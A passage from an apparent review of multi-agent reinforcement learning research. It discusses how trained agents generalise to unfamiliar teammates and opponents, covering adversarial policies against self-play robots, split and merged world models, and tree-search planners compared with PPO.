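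The significance tests in both tasks treat scenarios or customer profiles as the units, so they support claims only about these particular trained models.

### A team that did not miss its old member

LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, found no drop in performance when an unfamiliar agent replaced one member of a trained team. Their simulated team has two drones and two observers. The drones chase moving targets and recharge by capturing them. The observers can't capture targets, but when one spots a target, nearby drones can see it too. Each agent uses independent PPO (IPPO), which means it trains its own policy with PPO and treats the other three agents as part of its environment.

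In each test episode, one randomly chosen policy was replaced with one trained separately by a different algorithm, DDQN, a variant of DQN. The mean reward was 125.06 with the original team and 129.38 with the newcomer, a generalisation gap of about −4.

Results varied widely around those means, with standard deviations of 141.62 and 153.70. If each mean came from 100 episodes, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −45 to 37, so the data would still be compatible with a loss of almost 30%. This calculation covers only the variation between episodes, not between training runs. The test was also fairly easy because three of the four agents stayed the same, and a newcomer that happened to be good at its job could have hidden a loss in coordination. The result shows that the team did not collapse, but the test could have missed a moderate loss.

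LeRoy and Kolb's explanation is that the teammates kept changing as they learned, so no agent could settle into a routine that worked only with them. This is consistent with the results for defenders that trained alongside a learning attacker. Training with partners that are still learning can't be enough, though, because Lanctot and colleagues' laser-tag agents also learned together and still lost up to 72% of their return with a partner from another run.

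A more convincing reason is that the task doesn't require the drones to have a shared signal. An observer's sighting reaches a nearby drone automatically, whatever policy controls either of them, and a visible target is worth chasing no matter who found it. The targets also bounce around at random, which makes it hard for a pair to rely on a fixed sequence of moves. In a negotiation, by contrast, both sides must agree on how to divide the items, and a learner's offers are useful only if the other side responds as expected. Lanctot and colleagues' apple gatherers, who lost 0.3% with a stranger, are more like the drones than the negotiators.

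### Using memory to work out who the partner is

When a task does require coordination, a frozen policy with memory can still adjust. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested this in Overcooked, the soup-making game used in the experiments with erring partners. The learner was a recurrent network trained with PPO, and it was neither rewarded for predicting its partner nor designed to do so.

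The two jobs were preparing ingredients and serving soup. Each partner had a speed for each job, set by how many time steps it had to wait between actions. The waits came from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 in training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in the test. The learner could also tell its partner at any moment which job to do, so identifying the job its partner did faster brought a direct reward.

A feedforward network receives only the present observation, which can't show whether a motionless partner in the kitchen is slow or has just paused for one step. A recurrent network can build up evidence over several steps. The recurrent learner scored higher than a feedforward one trained with the same variety of partners. It also beat a recurrent learner trained with only one partner, so memory was not enough without training partners who differed in ways that were useful to remember.

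Mon-Williams and colleagues then tested whether the memory held the partner's speeds by training a linear classifier to predict them from the network's internal state. At the start of an episode, the classifier did no better than one trained on random numbers, but its accuracy rose as the learner saw more of its partner. This doesn't prove that the learner used the information, but the behaviour suggests that it did, since partners who were much faster at one job spent more of their time on that job.

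When the same network couldn't choose its partners' jobs, its memory contained less information about their speeds, even less than the memory of the learner that had trained with only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues also found that if the learner itself was too fast, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities. PPO apparently builds an implicit co-player model only when doing so increases its reward.

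In a harder test, the partner changed mid-episode. For 300 steps it was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and then the two speeds swapped. The rate of soup deliveries dropped at the switch and then recovered in all three kitchens tested, as the learner moved its partner to the other job. Half of the training episodes had contained a switch at an unpredictable time, so the learner had practised this kind of change. The test did not cover other kinds, such as a partner that starts ignoring instructions.

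These comparisons between learners describe good training runs more than typical ones. For each kitchen and type of learner, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained five policies and kept the one with the highest return at the end of training. The seeds in their test results vary the starting position but not the policy.

In another experiment, the learner could observe only its own square, its direction and whatever it was holding, so it couldn't see its partner. It had trained with partners that varied in how erratically they prepared ingredients, and the test partners acted at random 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the time. The recurrent learner delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for the one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for the feedforward one. A learner can evidently judge how reliable its partner is by whether ingredients turn up in the pot. However,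 the averages combine all six partners, so they don't show how the score falls as the errors increase.

### Stubborn, idle and unresponsive partners

Slow partners still do useful work, and a learner can often succeed with them without changing its own behaviour much. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, looked for situations where the learner had to adapt. They borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where a programmer specifies an unusual input and the correct output. Each test puts the learner in an Overcooked situation where the right response is obvious to a person, and checks whether the learner manages it within a time limit.

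Some of the tests concern the partner's behaviour:

- The partner insists on delivering the soup it is carrying and won't go around, so the learner has to get out of the way.
- The partner blocks the dispenser the learner needs, but the same item is available on a counter.
- The partner stands still, as a person might after leaving the keyboard, or moves at random. The learner has to notice this and take over the partner's jobs.

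Other tests used a normal partner but put the kitchen in an unusual state, for example with many objects left on the counters. The learners were recurrent PPO agents that had trained with imitations of human players or with a hand-designed model of one. Knott and colleagues trained five seeds of each and ran 50 episodes per test. None of the agents scored above 65%.

A hand-designed planning program, set to its most capable parameters, passed 86% of the tests of unusual kitchens and 95% of those in which the correct response to the partner was immediately clear, so the tests were not impossible. It also passed 75% of the tests that required noticing an idle or random partner over time, although it kept almost no record of the past. The recurrent agents did worse despite having a memory, which agrees with Mon-Williams and colleagues' finding that memory helps only if training gives the learner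 a reason to use it.

A pass rate can reveal failures that don't show up in an average return, though it doesn't measure a generalisation gap. When Knott and colleagues used positions from human games as starting points for training episodes, pass rates rose in nearly every category, but the average reward with 20 held-out partners stayed the same or fell. Most games with those partners never reached the awkward situations tested, so handling those situations better added little to the average.

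Scripted partners that don't react can cause trouble in larger tasks as well. In *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (Szot, Jain and colleagues, 2023), two simulated robots use depth cameras and a sense of their own movement to put household objects in their proper places. Any collision between the robots ends the episode in failure. The learners trained with eight varied learned policies as partners. Szot and colleagues then tested them with eight new learned partners and three scripted ones. Two of the scripts followed a fixed plan to move one of the two objects and never steered around the learner, and the third did nothing.

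The table gives success rates, averaged over three training seeds, for the paper's own method (BDP) and an older one (PBT). The methods differ in how they produce training partners.

| Learner and task | Training partners | New learned partners | New scripted partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDP, setting the table | 74.8% | 47.9% | 37.5% |
| BDP, tidying the house | 73.8% | 74.1% | 46.9% |
| PBT, setting the table | 46.7% | 31.4% | 27.1% |
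| PBT, tidying the house | 36.1% | 63.8% | 38.5% |

In every row, the scripted partners were harder to work with than the new learned ones. Szot and colleagues attribute this to the scripts not reacting to the learner, whereas every partner in training had adjusted to it. When both robots avoid collisions, each can be a little careless, but with an unresponsive partner the learner has to do all the avoiding. But the scripts also did at most half of the work, which would lower the success rate even without collisions. Separate scores for the idle script and the moving ones would help distinguish these causes.

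PBT did much better at tidying with new learned partners than with its training partners. Szot and colleagues note that some of the test partners were better at the tasks than the training partners.

### Opponents trained to beat one policy

None of these co-players was designed to hurt the learner as much as possible. An experimenter can look for one that does by freezing the learner, treating it as part of the opponent's environment, and searching for the opponent policy that minimises the learner's return. The learner's return against the opponent found this way is an upper bound on its worst-case return, because the search may have missed a more damaging policy.

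In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against simulated robots that had learned to compete through self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. The adversaries trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. They could observe their opponents' actions during play but not their opponents' weights.

In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to reach a line. The blocker from the original self-play training won 47% of episodes, while the adversary won 86%. The adversary lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

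Gleave and colleagues then hid the adversary from the runner by replacing its observed position with a typical starting position. The runner won 99% of episodes. A policy that ignored the adversary could therefore win almost every time, so the original runner's regret was at least 85 percentage points. Hiding the normal blocker in the same way reduced the runner's wins from 53% to 22%, which shows that the runner usually benefited from seeing its opponent.

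Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the falls. The runner had presumably never trained against a blocker that moved at random or lay limp, yet such blockers won less than 1% of episodes. Testing the runner only against a random opponent would have made it look extremely robust. In a penalty-kick game, however, random and limp opponents won 30–50% of the time against some victims, so the same test would have revealed a weakness.

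The attack also had limits. In a sumo game between humanoids, an opponent that falls over loses at once, so the adversary couldn't lie down and learned to kneel in the centre instead. It did well against one victim, but against two others it won only 62% and 45% of episodes, less than the best normal opponent. It did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the adversary can influence a victim more when the victim observes more of its joints (24 numbers for a humanoid's position and 15 for a four-legged robot's). The two bodies also differ in stability, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the result.

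Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner then lost its skill against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents preserved more of that skill, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the original one had. These adversaries now had to trip the runner physically, so the retraining had apparently removed the strange collapse without making the runner safe from other opponents.

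Researchers have since found similar adversaries for Go programs that search ahead before each move. Bystanders can also be adversaries. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents that had no part in the victims' task, and these agents sharply reduced the victims' success in StarCraft battles and simulated driving.

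## World models when the co-player changes

A world model trained on play with a scripted co-player learns both the physics and the co-player's script, because both determine what happens next. Whether it still predicts the physics correctly after the script changes depends on which actions it receives as input.

### Merged and split models

A merged model receives the state and the learner's own action, and predicts the next state. It never receives the co-player's action, so with enough data it approaches the transition function of the folded environment:

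P̂(s′ | s, a) ≈ P_μ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

The network learns the value of the sum but not its individual factors. If the co-player's script changes from μ to ν, the correct prediction becomes P_ν(s′ | s, a), but an engineer can't just swap ν in for μ because the network has no separate component for the script.

A split model receives both actions and needs a co-player model, μ̂, to supply the co-player's:

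P̂_μ̂(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ̂(b | s) P̂(s′ | s, a, b).

Here P̂(s′ | s, a, b) covers only the physics, which a new script leaves unchanged. Replacing μ̂ brings the predictions up to date.

At the junction, a merged model trained with the always-braking script predicts no collisions when the learner pulls out. It makes the same prediction for the constant-speed car, although the true collision probability is 0.5. A split model can predict 0.5 once its co-player model predicts that the other car will keep its speed. With the earlier payoffs, the predicted return from pulling out then drops from 1 to −4.5, so waiting, which earns 0.8, becomes the better choice.

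This works only if the training data show what happens when the other car carries on. A script that always brakes provides no such examples, so the split model's output for that case is a guess. Waiting is better whenever the collision probability exceeds 1.8% (0.2/11), so a rough guess above that threshold is good enough, but a guess of 1% would make the learner pull out. If the script slips at ε = 0.02 during training, 1,000 attempts to pull out include about ten in which the other car carries on and about five collisions, which is enough to show that the probability is above 1.8%.

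Training with several scripts makes even a merged model more flexible, provided it has a memory. Let h be the history of the episode and p(k | h) the probability, given that history, that the co-player is following script k. The best prediction is then

P̂(s′ | h, a) = Σ_k p(k | h) P_μk(s′ | s, a).

A recurrent network can approximate this mixture if its observations show how the co-player has behaved so far. With a single training script, the mixture has only one term, so the history contains no information about which script the network faces.

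### From a wrong prediction to a wrong action

Suppose DreamerV3, whose actor learns only from imagined sequences, trains at the junction with the always-braking script. Starting from a recorded moment at the stop line, the world model generates a sequence in which the learner pulls out, the other car slows and the learner gets across, with a predicted reward of 1. The critic raises its estimate for the moment before pulling out. Because it learns partly from its own estimates for later moments, the higher value spreads back to earlier ones, such as rolling up to the line without slowing. The actor then makes both rolling up without slowing and pulling out more likely.

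Every prediction in this chain is correct for the training environment. The policy fails with the constant-speed car because all its practice, real or imagined, was with the old script. A PPO policy would fail for the same reason. Imagined practice reduces the amount of real experience the policy needs, but it doesn't introduce new co-players.

DreamerV3's actor does not look ahead when it acts, so once the weights are frozen, even a perfect new co-player model would not change its behaviour. The actor would have to retrain on sequences imagined with the new model. An agent that plans before each move could use the new model immediately.

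The frozen agent still receives real observations, so it can revise its prediction that the other car will brake. But its recurrent summary now combines a history and an observation that never occurred together in training, so training never corrected the actor's response to that combination.

Imperfect models add their own errors, which accumulate because each imagined step starts from the previous prediction. If the model mispredicts the co-player's action at 2% of steps, 28% of 16-step sequences (1 − 0.98^16) and 64% of 50-step sequences contain at least one such error. The actor can also learn to seek out states whose value the model overestimates.

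Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, studied this problem with DreamerV3 on 31 single-agent tasks, using three seeds for each. One agent collected its own data. Another started from different initial weights and trained only on the first agent's complete record. The second agent often scored worse, although it had the same data. In a simple maze, only the agent that had collected its own data reached the goal. The places on its final route had a median of 650 visits in the data, compared with 54.5 for the other agent's route.

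Chen and colleagues explain the difference by self-correction. When an active agent's world model overrates a state, the policy leads the agent there, and the new data correct the model. An offline agent, which never acts during training, gets no such correction. At test time it reaches unfamiliar states, where poor predictions lead to poor actions, which take it to even less familiar states. Letting the offline agent collect 10% of its data itself was often enough to restore its performance, which supports this explanation. But the world model was not the only cause, since in some tasks the offline agent still did much worse when it used an exact copy of the active agent's world model throughout training.

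A co-player limits this self-correction. The learner can test the effects of its own actions, but it can't make a scripted co-player brake late. The model's errors about actions the co-player never takes remain, however long the learner trains.

### Air hockey against one opponent

*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024) tested whether imagined experience would generalise to new opponents, which still seemed possible at the time. It trained DreamerV3 in a robotics competition's simulator, where two robot arms play against each other. The agent observed the puck, its own arm and the position of the opponent's mallet, and chose a target position for its own mallet. The world model was a merged model because it received the agent's action but not the opponent's. It therefore had to learn how the opponent played in order to predict where the opponent's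 mallet would go next.

One agent trained only against the organisers' baseline opponent. The other trained by self-play, against a pool of up to 25 frozen opponents that included earlier versions of itself. Orsula ran 20 matches of 15 minutes for each pairing.

| Pairing | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline-trained agent v. baseline | 14.5 : 0.1 |
| Self-play agent v. baseline | 6.1 : 0.2 |
| Baseline-trained agent v. self-play agent | 0.7 : 14.3 |

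Specialising gave a margin of 14.4 goals a match against the baseline instead of 5.9, but the specialist lost heavily to the self-play agent. Orsula had hoped that learning from randomised imagined sequences would prepare an agent for unseen opponents, and concluded that this result disproved it. The randomness could produce many different rallies, but the opponent in them was always the baseline. Both agents also seem to have trained with noise in their own observations and actions, which evidently did not prepare the specialist for a different opponent either.

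The self-play agent may have been a much stronger opponent than the baseline, so the specialist's 0.7 to 14.3 loss may reflect the opponent's strength as well as its unfamiliarity. A third agent trained against the self-play agent would have helped to separate the two effects. The self-play agent had presumably never met the specialist either, yet it won easily.

Twenty matches are enough to show that these two agents differed, but Orsula seems to have trained only one agent of each type, so the scores don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. Orsula also chose to study only model-based learning. Without a PPO agent trained against the same baseline, the experiment can't show whether the world model increased or reduced overfitting.

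In a separate comparison, an agent trained on imagined sequences of 50 steps, or one second of play, beat an agent that used 25 steps by 3.9 to 2.0 and one that used 10 steps by 3.6 to 1.8. In this game, the benefit of looking further ahead apparently outweighed any extra accumulated error.

### Random actions in the training data

A split model needs examples of actions that the co-players would not normally take. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) supply them by replacing some actions in expert demonstrations with random ones. The strength of this intervention, σ, is the probability of replacement. The method is action noise with σ in place of ε, except that they add the noise to every agent's actions, including the learner's, and do so while collecting data for the model.

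The random actions break up correlations in expert behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car's model learns to accelerate because the car next to it moves, when the actual reason is the green light. In expert demonstrations, both cars always move when the light changes, so the data can't show whether the light or the neighbouring car matters. Having the neighbouring car sometimes move at random makes it possible to tell which one does.

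Ghosh and colleagues then prove an adjustment formula for predicting what happens when one agent takes action a:

P(s_{t+1} | do(a), h) = Σ_b P(s_{t+1} | a, b, h) P(b | h).

The notation do(a) means that something other than the agent's usual policy sets the action, and b stands for the actions of all the other agents. The first factor on the right is the physics, which the model learns. The second is the other agents' policy, which the user has to supply when running the model. The formula therefore describes a split model, which can predict play with a changed co-player only if the new policy is available.

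The proof assumes that agents' hidden intentions affect the next state only through their actions. For example, a driver's decision to run a yellow light affects the car's motion only through the throttle. The proof also assumes that agents act simultaneously, without reacting to each other's current actions.

How much data does this take? With n agents, the probability that all of them act at random in the same step is σ^n. Any particular combination of actions therefore occurs with probability at least σ^n/|A|, where |A| is the number of possible combinations. For problems with a finite number of states and actions, Ghosh and colleagues derive a bound on the model's worst one-step error, measured as the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state:

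error ≤ J / √(Nσ^n) + e₀.

N is the number of recorded transitions, J depends on the size of the problem, and e₀ is the error that remains because the network is imperfect. To keep the first term constant while going from two agents to four at σ = 0.25, N has to grow 16-fold. J also grows, because it contains √|A|, where |A| is the number of action combinations. If each agent has five actions, |A| rises from 25 to 625, which requires a further 25-fold increase in N. Adding two agents therefore multiplies the data requirement by at least 400.

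A second bound limits the error in a policy's predicted return to the one-step error times 2γR_max/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest possible reward. At γ = 0.99 this multiplier is 19,800 R_max, while no two returns can differ by more than 200 R_max. The bound is therefore uninformative once the one-step error exceeds about 1%. It shows why small errors can matter over long horizons, but it doesn't realistically estimate how much they affect the return.

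The experiments used three small coordination tasks: opening two doors in the right order, navigating without colliding, and passing another agent in a narrow corridor with a recess. Ghosh and colleagues trained networks to predict the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, at values of σ from 0.01 to 0.99. They measured prediction error on trajectories from an adversarial policy that behaved very differently from the experts. The error fell by up to two orders of magnitude as σ rose.

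The two-door task showed no such trend until the researchers increased its data from about 84,000 to 2 million transitions, after which error fell by about a factor of ten. In the corridor task with the larger dataset, models trained with moderate noise (σ between 0.25 and 0.5) were the most accurate on near-expert play, and error rose steeply at σ = 0.99. Agents that act almost entirely at random rarely reach situations where they have to coordinate, and the data at σ = 0.99 covered only 13% of those situations.

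#### The noise matters more than the causal graph

Ghosh and colleagues' method, ICWM, also estimates a causal graph of which variables influence which, and uses it as a mask that weakens the network's less relevant inputs. They analysed 1,240 trained models to see whether this helps. Within comparable groups, models with more accurate graphs made better predictions under adversarial policies, with a correlation of 0.59 between graph error and prediction error. But the correlation was 0.69 for a plain network that never received the graph. Raising σ improved both the graph and the predictions, and the correlation disappeared (−0.01) when σ was held constant.

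The plain network matched ICWM under changed policies when it could observe the full state. In other comparisons in the paper, at σ = 0.99, ICWM's error was about a tenth of the plain network's in the corridor and navigation tasks, which fits this conclusion less well. The graph did help with certain changes to the environment. When the researchers stretched the two-door room and agents could see only part of it, ICWM's error was about half the plain network's.

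All the models received every agent's action as input, so these experiments compare different training data for split models rather than split models with merged ones.

In an analysis of tic-tac-toe, two experts who never deviate play the same game every time, so even a million games contain only 10 of the 5,478 reachable boards. The best noise level depends on what the model will need to predict. For single departures from expert play, replacing about 28% of moves with random ones works best, and 112 games are enough to include 90% of these departures. A hundred completely random games include only 32% of them, because they quickly leave the expert's path. Completely random play is the most efficient way to cover 90% of all boards, taking 2,955 games, while a million games with 25% random moves fall slightly short. This suggests using mild noise to prepare a model for a co-player that occasionally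 slips, and stronger noise for one that follows an entirely different rule.

Seeing more boards does not fully explain the benefit of training on noisy data. Ghosh and colleagues built datasets that kept the boards from the noisy data but replaced every move with the expert's choice. Models trained on the original noisy data made better predictions in every comparison. A model evidently has to see different actions in the same situation to learn what each action does.

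Nearly all of these results measure how well a model predicts the next state. Prediction error can fall without raising return, for example if the model improves only on parts of the state that don't affect any decision. In the one test of behaviour, an agent chose tic-tac-toe moves by simulating possible continuations. When O moved first instead of X, ICWM's choices improved as it looked further ahead, but the plain network's did not, because its simulated games soon became impossible. In a version where marks fell to the bottom of the board, every model failed. Both versions change the game's rules but not the co-player's policy, so no experiment in the paper measures how much return a trained policy loses when the co-player changes.

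### Keeping the physics and replacing the co-player

Smith and Wellman (2024) come closer to testing this in *Co-Learning Empirical Games & World Models*, because they train policies with a split model. Their main game is Harvest, in which two players pick apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. The world model receives both players' observations and actions, and predicts their next observations and rewards.

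They first varied the policies whose play the model trained on. Two of the three available policies, A and B below, came from PSRO, Lanctot and colleagues' method for building a collection of policies by repeatedly adding a best response to a mixture of the existing ones. The third acted at random. Each model trained on a million transitions. The table gives each model's average prediction loss (lower is better) over 16 pairings of these three policies and a fourth that no model had trained on.

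| Policies in the training data | Observation loss | Reward loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.63 | 3.27 |
| A | 5.33 | 1.55 |
| B | 4.25 | 1.52 |
| A and B | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| A and random | 1.99 | 1.45 |
| B and random | 1.83 | 1.78 |
| A, B and random | 1.45 | 1.62 |

Models trained on more policies had fewer unfamiliar pairings to predict, which alone would lower their average loss. But adding the random policy to A reduced observation loss far more than adding B did, even though both combinations cover four of the 16 pairings. This agrees with Ghosh and colleagues' finding that random actions are particularly informative.

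Adding the random policy to the training data did not measurably improve reward loss, and it improved only some measures of observation quality. The model trained on A and B predicted 83% of observations correctly, compared with 68% for the model trained on all three policies. Observation loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so training on random play may have reduced those mistakes while making the most likely prediction less accurate.

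Smith and Wellman then used a world model to train a policy against the fourth co-player. They kept the model's physics but replaced μ̂ with the new co-player's actual policy. The learner practised in the model for 10,000 updates before continuing in the real game. Averaged over five seeds, it reached a return of 31.17, compared with 23.00 for a learner with the same amount of real experience but no practice in the model. With a less accurate world model, the return was 26.05, which is within the uncertainty of the 23.00 result.

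Planning at decision time was more sensitive to errors. A learner that used the model to look one step ahead reached only 9.98 without earlier training on experience simulated by the model, compared with 44.11 with it. Smith and Wellman suggest that the value function needs early training on the model's predicted states, because otherwise its estimates for those states are unreliable and the search picks bad actions.

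The gains show that knowledge of the physics can carry over to a new co-player, but they aren't evidence that a frozen policy is robust, because the learner trained with the new co-player in both the model and the real game. The learner also had direct access to that co-player's policy, which is realistic for a script the designer has written but not for a stranger.

Smith and Wellman combine the two ideas in Dyna-PSRO, which trains a world model on the varied play that PSRO produces and uses the model to speed up the search for new policies. In Harvest, after 3.2 million experiences (each a sequence of 20 transitions), Dyna-PSRO had found a solution that no policy from either method could improve on. Ordinary PSRO had not found one after 20 million.

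### When the other co-players must react too

When there are several co-players, replacing one can also make the model mispredict the others. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, found this in learned traffic simulators that normally control every car. They made one car retrace its recorded path and left the rest to the model. In one scene, the recorded car stopped as the light turned yellow, and the simulated car behind drove into it. When the model controlled both cars, the front car continued through the junction, so the car behind did not need to brake.

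Schofield and colleagues counted how often replaying one car's recorded real-world driving lowered a simulation's realism score by more than 0.05. Across 4,393 scenarios, this happened in 16.7% for the model TrafficBots and 35.6% for GUMP. GUMP scored higher than TrafficBots when it controlled everything, so the usual test would have favoured the model that was more often affected. A third model, SMART, was affected in only 0.6% of scenarios. It had learned to continue recorded traffic, while the other two had trained on traffic they generated themselves.

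A policy trained in the faulty simulators could learn, for example, not to stop at yellow lights if stopping often leads to a collision from behind. Schofield and colleagues reduced the problem in TrafficBots by letting each car follow its recorded path with probability 0.1 during training. The share of affected scenarios fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, with almost no change in the ordinary realism score. The researchers did not train driving policies in either version, so the effect on return is unknown.

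### Inferring an unfamiliar teammate

If the new co-player's policy is unavailable, the agent has to infer it from the co-player's behaviour. *Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes a version of DreamerV3 that does this for teammates. It divides the random part of the model's internal state in two, z = [z_env, z_team]. The model uses z_env to reconstruct the agent's observations and z_team to predict the teammate's next action. It then uses both agents' actions to compute the next internal state, as in a split model.

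A training loss penalises the model for giving a low probability to the action the teammate takes. A second term penalises abrupt changes in the teammate part between steps. During imagined practice, the model would sample different values of z_team so that the actor and critic learn to work with different partners. At test time, the agent would update z_team from the teammate's observed actions while keeping its weights fixed.

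The proposal includes an evaluation plan but no results. Leroy-Stone would start with simple particle simulations to check whether the two parts separate, then test coordination with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked and robustness to wider changes in Melting Pot. Measures would include return with new partners, both at first meeting and after a few interactions.

The separation is the least certain part. If a scripted teammate's action always follows from the visible state, the environment part can predict the action's effects without z_team, and the model may still merge the two. Varied training partners would make merging harder, since they would act differently in the same state. Changing the partner in an otherwise identical kitchen would directly test whether the model still correctly predicts the effects of each pair of actions.

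## Model-based and model-free agents under the same change

To test whether planning makes an agent more robust, an experimenter has to prepare a planner and a model-free agent with the same co-players, then change those co-players in the same way for both. Schwartz and colleagues did this with tree search and PPO. Planning usually raised the return when the planner's list of possible co-players was correct, and often lowered it when the list was wrong.

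### Six tasks and two populations of co-players

The six tasks take place on small grids with one other agent. Two are cooperative (a reaching task and a hunt by two predators), and in two others, driving and foraging, the agents' interests partly conflict. The last two come from a pursuit game. The learner is the pursuer in one and the evader in the other, where it has to reach a goal without being seen. In most of the tasks, the learner observes only part of the grid.

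For each task, Schwartz and colleagues assembled two populations of five or six co-player policies. They prepared each method with one population and tested it with both, then repeated this with the populations swapped, giving four pairings. This crossed design cancels out any difference in difficulty between the populations.

The model-free agent was a recurrent PPO policy trained with a randomly chosen member of its population in each episode. Schwartz and colleagues trained five seeds for each population and task, and each policy took up to 48 hours on 32 processors and a graphics card. The planners needed no such training but searched for 0.1, 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds before every move. At 20 seconds a move, a 50-step episode takes nearly 17 minutes.

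The four pure planners differ mainly in their co-player models:

- POMCP assumes that the co-player moves at random.
- INTMCP assumes that the co-player is also a planner, with a simpler model of the agents around it.
- IPOMCP treats the policies in its population as candidates and updates a probability for each.
- POTMMCP does the same, and also uses the candidate policies to steer the search towards promising moves.

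The hybrid is POTMMCP with the trained PPO policy steering the search.

### With known co-players, search usually helps

When the test co-players came from the familiar population, the hybrid with enough search time had a higher average return than PPO or any pure planner. POTMMCP with 20 seconds of search matched PPO's average, and beat PPO at driving and at the predators' hunt. The driving episodes ended as follows, with 20 seconds of search for every method except PPO:

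| Method | Crashed | Reached the goal | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4.14% | 93.12% | 2.74% |
| IPOMCP | 0.98% | 97.46% | 1.56% |
| POTMMCP | 0.12% | 99.88% | 0.00% |
| Hybrid | 0.46% | 99.51% | 0.03% |

Schwartz and colleagues suggest that PPO crashes in situations it rarely met in training, whereas a planner can work out the consequences of its moves in any situation. This fits what we know about network outputs that training never corrected. But they didn't report how often the situations that led to crashes came up in training, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The crash rates also apply only to known co-players.

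In two tasks, no pure planner reached PPO's return even with the correct candidates. In the foraging task, 5 million starting states are consistent with the learner's first observation. The planners represent their beliefs with a sample of at most 2,320 guesses, called particles. If all starting states are equally likely, the sample includes the true one less than 0.05% of the time. Many features of the task never change after the start, so a planner that lacks the right guess at first never acquires it. The hybrid's return in this task fell as its search time rose.

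The evader's goal was too many steps away for the planners to find a safe route, so they concentrated on hiding. PPO found routes, but only after a billion training steps, ten times as many as it used for the pursuer.

### With unfamiliar co-players, the advantage disappears

Every method prepared with a population, including PPO, did worse with unfamiliar co-players. But PPO now had a higher average return than any pure planner. The pure planners did no better than PPO in five of the six tasks, and the hybrid did worse than PPO in four. More search no longer reliably helped, and the hybrid's average return fell slightly as its search time increased.

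At 20 seconds per move, POTMMCP matched PPO with known co-players but fell behind with unfamiliar ones, so its generalisation gap was larger. The hybrid also had a larger gap than PPO, because it led PPO with known co-players and lost that lead with unfamiliar ones.

POMCP and INTMCP, which model co-players without using either population, generally did worse than the other methods. Planning therefore usually worked better with a list of plausible but wrong co-players than with the assumption that co-players act randomly.

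### How a wrong co-player model leads to a wrong move

A planner that can't observe the whole state has to infer the hidden part, and the inference depends on its model of the co-player. With a particle filter, the planner keeps a set of guesses, called particles, each of which combines a possible state with a possible policy and history for the co-player. After every move, the planner simulates each particle one step forward and keeps those whose simulated observation matches the real one.

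Suppose a parked lorry briefly hides the other car at the junction. All the planner's candidate drivers would brake there with probability 0.9, so about 90% of the particles have the car standing still behind the lorry. The actual driver never brakes, and the car is about to emerge. Most of the particles therefore have the car in the wrong position, even though the planner's model of the road is perfect. Searching for longer from this belief makes the planner's answer more precise but doesn't correct the car's position.

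In the hybrid, a longer search also reduces the influence of the PPO policy. A common form of the search rule tries the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c p(a) √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average simulated return of action a, p(a) is its probability under the PPO policy, n(a) is the number of simulations of a, and N is the total number so far. The second term at first favours the actions most probable under PPO, but it shrinks as simulations accumulate, until the choice depends on Q(a).

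This example uses c = 1.25, the value in the study, and returns scaled from 0 to 1. PPO correctly gives waiting a probability of 0.9 and pulling out 0.1. Because of the wrong belief about the hidden car, the simulations give estimated returns of 0.7 for pulling out and 0.5 for waiting. If these estimates stay constant, waiting receives 8 of the first 10 simulations, about half of the first 100 and 17% of the first 1,000. A hybrid that plays the action it has simulated most would wait after 10 simulations and pull out after 1,000.

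The measurements are consistent with this account. In most tasks, the hybrid and POTMMCP gave the true state a lower probability with unfamiliar co-players than with known ones for much of the episode. Foraging was the exception, because beliefs were poor even with known co-players. The hybrid also predicted unfamiliar co-players' actions less accurately.

Changing IPOMCP's planning population changes only its list of candidates, so the wrong candidates must cause the drop in return. It is less clear how much of the loss comes from misjudging the present state and how much from mispredicting the co-player's next moves, since both got worse together. Showing the planner the true state while keeping the wrong candidates could separate the two effects.

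### What the comparison leaves open

All the planners had an exact model of the environment. DreamerV3 learns its model, which would introduce errors, so these results don't show how it would compare with PPO.

In driving and foraging, the populations differed in type as well as familiarity, since one consisted entirely of scripts and the other entirely of trained networks. The paper's table of average returns for every pair of drivers shows how much this can matter. Trained drivers averaged 0.87 with one another and 0.72 with scripted drivers, while scripted drivers averaged 0.61 with one another and 0.63 with trained ones. A smaller change, such as from one cautious script to another, might have been easier for the planners to handle. Schwartz and colleagues averaged the two directions of transfer, so their results don't show whether scripts or networks were the better preparation.

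### Search in rare positions: the case of Go

Go should be a clear test of whether planning protects an agent in rare states, because both players see the whole board and the program knows the rules exactly. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a network trained by self-play with tree search. Its search still includes a model of the other player, who is assumed to choose moves as KataGo would.

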